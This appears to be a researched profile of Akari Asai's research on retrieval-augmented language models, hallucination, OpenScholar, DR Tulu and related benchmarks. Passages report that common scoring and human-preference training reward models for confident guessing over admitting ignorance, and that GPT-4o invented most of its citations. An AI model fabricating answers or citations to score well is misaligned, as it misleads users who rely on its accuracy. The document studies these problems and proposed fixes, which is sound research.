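The misclassification rate measures how often the model's probabilities fail to separate valid statements from false ones. V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible false ones, and δ measures poor calibration and is usually small after pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, and each has 364 wrong alternatives, so |V|/|E| is small and the bound is high. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This agrees with the PopQA results, in which models made the most errors on rarely mentioned facts.

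The later stages of training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. For a model that is 80 per cent sure, the expected score from guessing is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. Under ordinary scoring the expected score is 0.8, so it should guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their preferences can also reward fabrication.

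PopQA uses the ordinary scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. A model that answered "I don't know" to every obscure question would score zero, even though it never hallucinated. The PopQA results are good evidence that size did little for long-tail knowledge in the models tested, but weaker evidence about hallucination. Those models date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe the systems of 2026. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, with no web search. None of the three gave the right title or year. This is only an anecdote, but it shows the same kind of failure in much newer models.

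Neither Asai nor Kalai and colleagues expect size alone to stop hallucination. Asai would retrieve the missing fact. Kalai and colleagues would change how models are scored. They accept that retrieval reduces hallucination, and credit Lewis and Shuster, among others, with showing it, but they argue that a model still gains by guessing whenever a search fails. Self-RAG partly addresses this because it can discard sentences that its own tokens mark as unsupported, but its question-answering tests gave no credit for abstaining.

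Asai's case is strongest for recent events, because a model can't have memorised events that happened after its training. In RealTime QA, a project led by Jungo Kasai that she joined, GPT-3 answered 179 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes of June and July 2022. It scored 39.7 per cent on its own, 45.8 per cent with passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 69.3 per cent with articles from a Google search. A better way of scoring models might teach them to decline such questions, but they would still need new information to answer them.

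### When people do not write like a benchmark

Asai later helped show a weakness of retrieval itself. For *Out of Style*, a paper for the EACL 2026 conference, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions from four data sets to be less formal, less readable or more polite. "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" They also added typos and translated questions into Afrikaans and back to make the grammar awkward. They tested two retrievers and nine open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

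On PopQA, the rewriting lowered accuracy by 22.5 per cent on average with retrieval and by 10.8 per cent without it. The retriever often missed the right passage, and the model then worked from a wrong one. In the worst case, informal wording cut the share of useful passages that Contriever found by 40 per cent. Polite wording did the least damage. Larger models were more robust to hard-to-read questions, but not to questions translated into Afrikaans and back. The percentages are relative falls, so a system with retrieval can lose more and still answer more questions correctly. Some rewrites damaged the question, as when translation changed the name of the ship HMS Blankney to "HMS Blankey", although the team found in manual checks that most rewrites kept the question's meaning.

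A second model that re-sorted the retrieved passages recovered part of the loss. The systems still worked best for people who wrote in the style of a benchmark, which matters for Asai's aim of equal access to information.

### The dissertation and its reception

Asai completed *Beyond Scaling* in 2025, with Hajishirzi, Luke Zettlemoyer and Yulia Tsvetkov on the reading committee. In it, she calls models that keep all their knowledge in their weights "monolithic" and argues for augmented language models, which researchers design and train to work with other components. Retrieval is her main example, and OpenScholar, a system for reviewing scientific literature, is her main application. She argues that enlarging the model will not be enough, but she does not treat scale as useless. Her own evidence includes gains from a larger datastore, and in the same study better-trained models made more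 use of retrieved text on reasoning tasks.

The work earned her a place on MIT Technology Review's Japanese list of innovators under 35 in 2024, and on its global list and Forbes's 30 Under 30 Asia in 2025. Her dissertation received the AAAI/ACM SIGAI dissertation award for research in artificial intelligence.

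## The Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon, 2024 to 2026

OpenScholar, the main application in Asai's dissertation, answers questions about scientific research by searching 45 million open-access papers. She led the project as a doctoral student, with colleagues from the University of Washington, four other universities, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Meta. The team released the system in November 2024 and published a paper about it in *Nature* on 4 February 2026.

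Unlike the Tesla question, a question about the state of research on a subject can rarely be answered from one passage, so the system has to find several relevant papers and combine their findings. Asai said in the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) that the team first tried giving a model Google's search results. The model sometimes cited less relevant papers, relied on a single paper or drew on a blog post.

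### How OpenScholar writes an answer

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe a process with five steps.

1. **Search.** The team cut the papers into blocks of 250 words, which gave more than 230 million passages. A version of Contriever with extra training on scientific papers finds the 100 passages closest to the question. The system also looks up keywords in Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and runs a web search limited to academic sites.
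2. **Reranking.** A second model, the reranker, reads the question and each passage side by side, which the retriever cannot do, and scores the passage again. The system also takes account of how often other papers cite the source, and accepts no more than three passages from any one paper. For questions that need several papers, the best ten passages go to the language model.
3. **Draft and criticism.** The language model writes a draft with citations, followed by up to three comments on how to improve it. One comment might be that the draft covers only question answering and needs results from other tasks. If something is missing, the model also writes a new search query.
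4. **Revision.** The model works through the comments one at a time, searching again where necessary, and rewrites the answer after each.
5. **Citation check.** The model checks that the retrieved passages support each claim that needs evidence, and inserts any missing citations.

Self-RAG could evaluate its sentences only with a fixed set of tokens, but OpenScholar writes its comments in ordinary sentences, which can address anything from organisation to gaps in the evidence.

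The process works with existing models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the team also wanted a small open model that could do it well. There was little suitable training data, so the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B write questions based on 10,000 paper abstracts and answer them using the five steps. When the same model compared each final answer with its first draft, it rated the first draft higher about 20 per cent of the time, because repeated revision had made the answer redundant or changed it too much. The team kept the better version if it scored at least 4.5 out of 5 both for organisation and for factual and citation accuracy. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a mix of these examples and other data.

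### Testing the citations

To test the system, the team built ScholarQABench, which has 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. For 100 computer science questions, experts also listed the points a good answer should contain, an average of 4.4 per question. These points make up 60 per cent of the correctness score, and general qualities such as length and use of citations make up the rest. A language model grades the answers.

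The table gives the results on these 100 questions. Citation F1 combines the share of claims that have adequate citations with the share of citations that support their claims. PaperQA2, another system for reviewing literature, uses GPT-4o.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 | Cost per question (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar, 8B model | 51.1 | 47.9 | 0.003 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | 0.05 |
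| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | 0.30 to 2.30 |

The 8B model beat GPT-4o and PaperQA2 on correctness. PaperQA2 cited its sources just as well but cost at least a hundred times as much to run. The team had to run PaperQA2 without access to paywalled papers, which may have hurt its performance.

GPT-4o's citation score is near zero because most of the papers it cited did not exist. It is usually said to have invented 78 to 90 per cent of its citations, but the detailed results give 79 per cent in computer science and 95 per cent in biomedicine. These figures are for a May 2024 version of the model without a search tool. The 8B version of OpenScholar invented none in the same test, because it cites passages it has retrieved. A real paper can still fail to support the sentence that cites it, and OpenScholar's citation F1 was only 48. Asai and colleagues think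 the measure may be too strict, because it checks each sentence separately and a citation in the next sentence sometimes covers both.

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the reranker, the 8B model's citation F1 fell from 47.9 to 28.2. The criticism and revision steps raised GPT-4o's correctness from 55.1 to 57.7 and its citation F1 from 31.0 to 39.5. They barely changed the 8B model's correctness and made its citations slightly worse. One likely reason is that the 8B model had already been trained on revised answers, which the team hoped would let it write well at the first attempt.

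### The comparison with experts

The team had 12 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers write answers to 108 questions, which took an average of 56 minutes per answer. Sixteen experts, including these 12, then compared the human answers with the systems' answers. No one judged answers to their own questions.

| System | Experts preferred the system (%) | Tie (%) | Experts preferred the human answer (%) |
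|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar, 8B model | 51 | 12 | 37 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70 | 7 | 23 |
| GPT-4o alone | 32 | 14 | 54 |

The experts liked OpenScholar's answers mainly because they covered more material. The answers were also much longer than the human ones. The two versions averaged 706 and 1,447 words, against 424 for the human answers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026). To see whether length explained the preference, the team shortened 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words. Experts preferred the shortened answers or rated them equal to the human ones in 75 per cent of cases, close to the 77 per cent for the full-length answers, so length was probably not the main reason.

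The experts' comparison is weaker evidence about accuracy. They spent about five minutes on each pair, and the team measured citation accuracy separately. Asai and colleagues warn that the experts may have paid more attention to the quality of the writing than to whether the claims were correct. Some experts also complained that OpenScholar cited outdated papers or missed the most important ones. The preprint lists other limitations: the 8B model in particular still makes factual errors, the system does not use papers whose licences restrict access, and the benchmark has no social science questions. The researchers think such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature, according to *Nature*'s press release (Nature Asia, 2026).

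Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, objected in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations* (2026) that the study compares OpenScholar only with models that have since become obsolete, and that nobody had tested it against GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or commercial deep research tools. In his experience, the newer models invent far fewer citations than GPT-4o did. The study therefore does not show whether a specialised system still has an advantage. However, it also compares GPT-4o with and without OpenScholar, and this result does not depend on which model is newest. Experts' preference rose from 32 to 70 per cent when OpenScholar was added.

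More than 30,000 people have used the public demo, sending it nearly 90,000 queries. Hajishirzi said the team realised from the responses that colleagues and other scientists were actively using the system. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) traces the report-writing feature of Asta, the institute's research assistant, to this work.

### Training a model to do research

Asai returned to Ai2 as a research scientist in July 2025, four years after her internship there, and stayed until August 2026. Much of her work in this period was on deep research agents, systems that run many searches by themselves and write a long report with citations. Unlike OpenScholar, which always follows the same five steps, these agents decide what to do next after each search.

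Asai shares first authorship of *DR Tulu* (2025) with Rulin Shao, Shannon Zejiang Shen and Hamish Ivison. The paper introduces an open agent with 8 billion parameters that can search the web, open pages and reason about the results before searching again. The agent's instructions require it to give evidence for every non-trivial claim and attach each citation to the exact words it supports.

The team trained DR Tulu with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times, receives a reward for each attempt and adjusts its weights to make high rewards more likely. Most open agents had learned this way from questions with short answers, where the reward is easy to compute because a program only has to check whether the answer to the Tesla question is "1943". Such training prepares a model poorly for writing reports. A report on treatments for a disease has no single correct wording,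 and it can leave out the most important trial even if every sentence is accurate.

An alternative is to grade each report against a rubric, a list of things a good report should do. But a list written before training can't include evidence the model discovers later. It also becomes less useful as the model improves, since a requirement that every report meets no longer separates better reports from worse ones.

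DR Tulu's rubrics therefore change during training, a method the team calls reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics. The changes reflect what the model has found and how its current reports differ. For example, if the model writes several reports on the same treatment and one search turns up a recent trial that contradicts earlier studies, the rubric can add a requirement to discuss that trial, so that reports that discuss it score higher.

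DR Tulu substantially outperformed earlier open agents on four benchmarks of long reports in science, healthcare and general subjects. It matched or beat proprietary agents at a lower cost per query, according to the summary by Asai and her co-authors. Asai told Scallan that these competitors included OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini. The results compare systems available in 2025, so Turner's objection about OpenScholar could also apply to them.

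### Rewarding answers with no errors

Reinforcement learning can also target hallucination directly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), by Tong Chen, Asai and three colleagues, proposes checking a response against retrieved text and giving it a reward of one if everything in it is factually correct, and zero otherwise. A biography with nine true statements and one false one would receive zero, compared with 0.9 under a reward based on the share of true statements.

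The team tested the method on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and found that it reduced the hallucination rate in longer responses by 39.3 per cent. In short answers, the models learned to write "I don't know" when their parametric knowledge was insufficient, and gave 44.4 per cent fewer wrong answers on PopQA and 21.7 per cent fewer on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These percentages are relative reductions in errors, and correct answers did not necessarily increase by as much, because declining to answer also removes an error.

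Changing the training reward thus led the models to abstain, which Kalai and colleagues had argued most tests discourage. The models also kept their abilities in mathematics, coding and following instructions, whereas continuous rewards improved accuracy but made the responses worse in other ways.

### A retriever for agents

A deep research agent writes out its reasoning before each search, but a conventional retriever receives only the query that follows. In *AgentIR* (March 2026), Chen, Ma and colleagues, including Asai, give the example of an agent that searches for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". A conventional retriever treated this as a query about video game studios. The agent's reasoning showed that it was looking for a Grammy-winning musician, probably in progressive house.

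AgentIR searches with a single vector that combines the agent's reasoning and its query. The reasoning guides the search, as written instructions do in TART, Asai's earlier retriever. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark whose questions can take more than 20 searches, an open agent reached 68 per cent accuracy with AgentIR, 52 per cent with a conventional neural retriever twice the size, and 37 per cent with keyword search. The agent also needed about five fewer searches per question than with the same retriever before the new training.

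### Carnegie Mellon

Asai joined Carnegie Mellon in autumn 2026 as an assistant professor in the Language Technologies Institute, with a courtesy appointment in the Machine Learning Department. She had divided her time between Seattle and Pittsburgh the academic year before. She had also announced that she would recruit two or three doctoral students.

In October 2026 she became one of 22 early career fellows of AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Kohlhaas (2026) reports in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* that these fellows and six senior ones will share up to 16 million dollars over three years. Asai will study how agents can support scientific discovery by using papers, data and tools, interacting with laboratory environments and judging claims by the evidence. This goes well beyond OpenScholar, which works only with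 published research.

She also holds office hours every Friday, open to anyone inside or outside Carnegie Mellon who wants to discuss research or careers. She intends them especially for people with little access to mentoring, and has put her own past application materials online for the same reason. In *Joining us*, Asai asks undergraduates and master's students who want to join a project for 10 to 20 hours a week, and advises them against taking on several projects at once. She gave young researchers similar advice in the 2026 interview, saying that her most cited paper and her *Nature* paper had each taken a year or more, and that she had worried at the time about spending so long on one project.

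### Views on risk and openness

Asai's public comments on the risks of language models are mostly about reliability. She told Scallan that invented facts, outdated knowledge and answers that are hard to verify are "especially problematic in high-stakes domains like scientific research". She describes hallucination and copyright on her group's page as "safety and societal issues" that she studies.

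Her work on copyright includes CopyBench (2024), a test of how much language models reproduce from copyrighted novels. Tong Chen led the project, and Asai was one of the main co-authors. Earlier tests had looked for copied wording, but courts also consider other similarities, so CopyBench also checks whether a model reuses a book's events and characters. Larger models copied more. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, the rate of literal copying rose from 0.2 to 10.5 per cent, and that of non-literal copying from 2.3 to 5.9 per cent. Training a model to behave as its developers intend could reduce literal copying but sometimes increased non-literal copying, so a test of wording alone could make a model seem safer than it was.

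Retrieval raises additional copyright questions because a system can copy text from its datastore as well as text it memorized during training. The OpenScholar team avoided licence-protected papers and left the question of how to use them fairly to future work.

In the 2026 interview, Asai lists understanding the risks of language models among the field's remaining challenges, but does not say which risks she means. She does not discuss catastrophic risk or AI regulation there or on her group's page, so these sources do not show her views on either. She also spoke about language models and agents on the Delta Institute podcast in October 2025 and, according to her *Press & Talks*, on a panel at the G1 Global conference that November.

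Asai believes a significant gap remains between proprietary and open models, especially on long and difficult tasks. She wants to narrow it partly because scientists often need to adapt a model to their own field or laboratory, which they can't easily do by writing better prompts for a proprietary system. Her teams released the code, data and models for OpenScholar and DR Tulu. She also contributed to Olmo 3, a family of language models for which Ai2 published the training data and every intermediate version.

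The version of OpenScholar that experts liked best used GPT-4o, a closed model. The team warned that OpenAI could change the model at any time, which would make the results hard to reproduce exactly.
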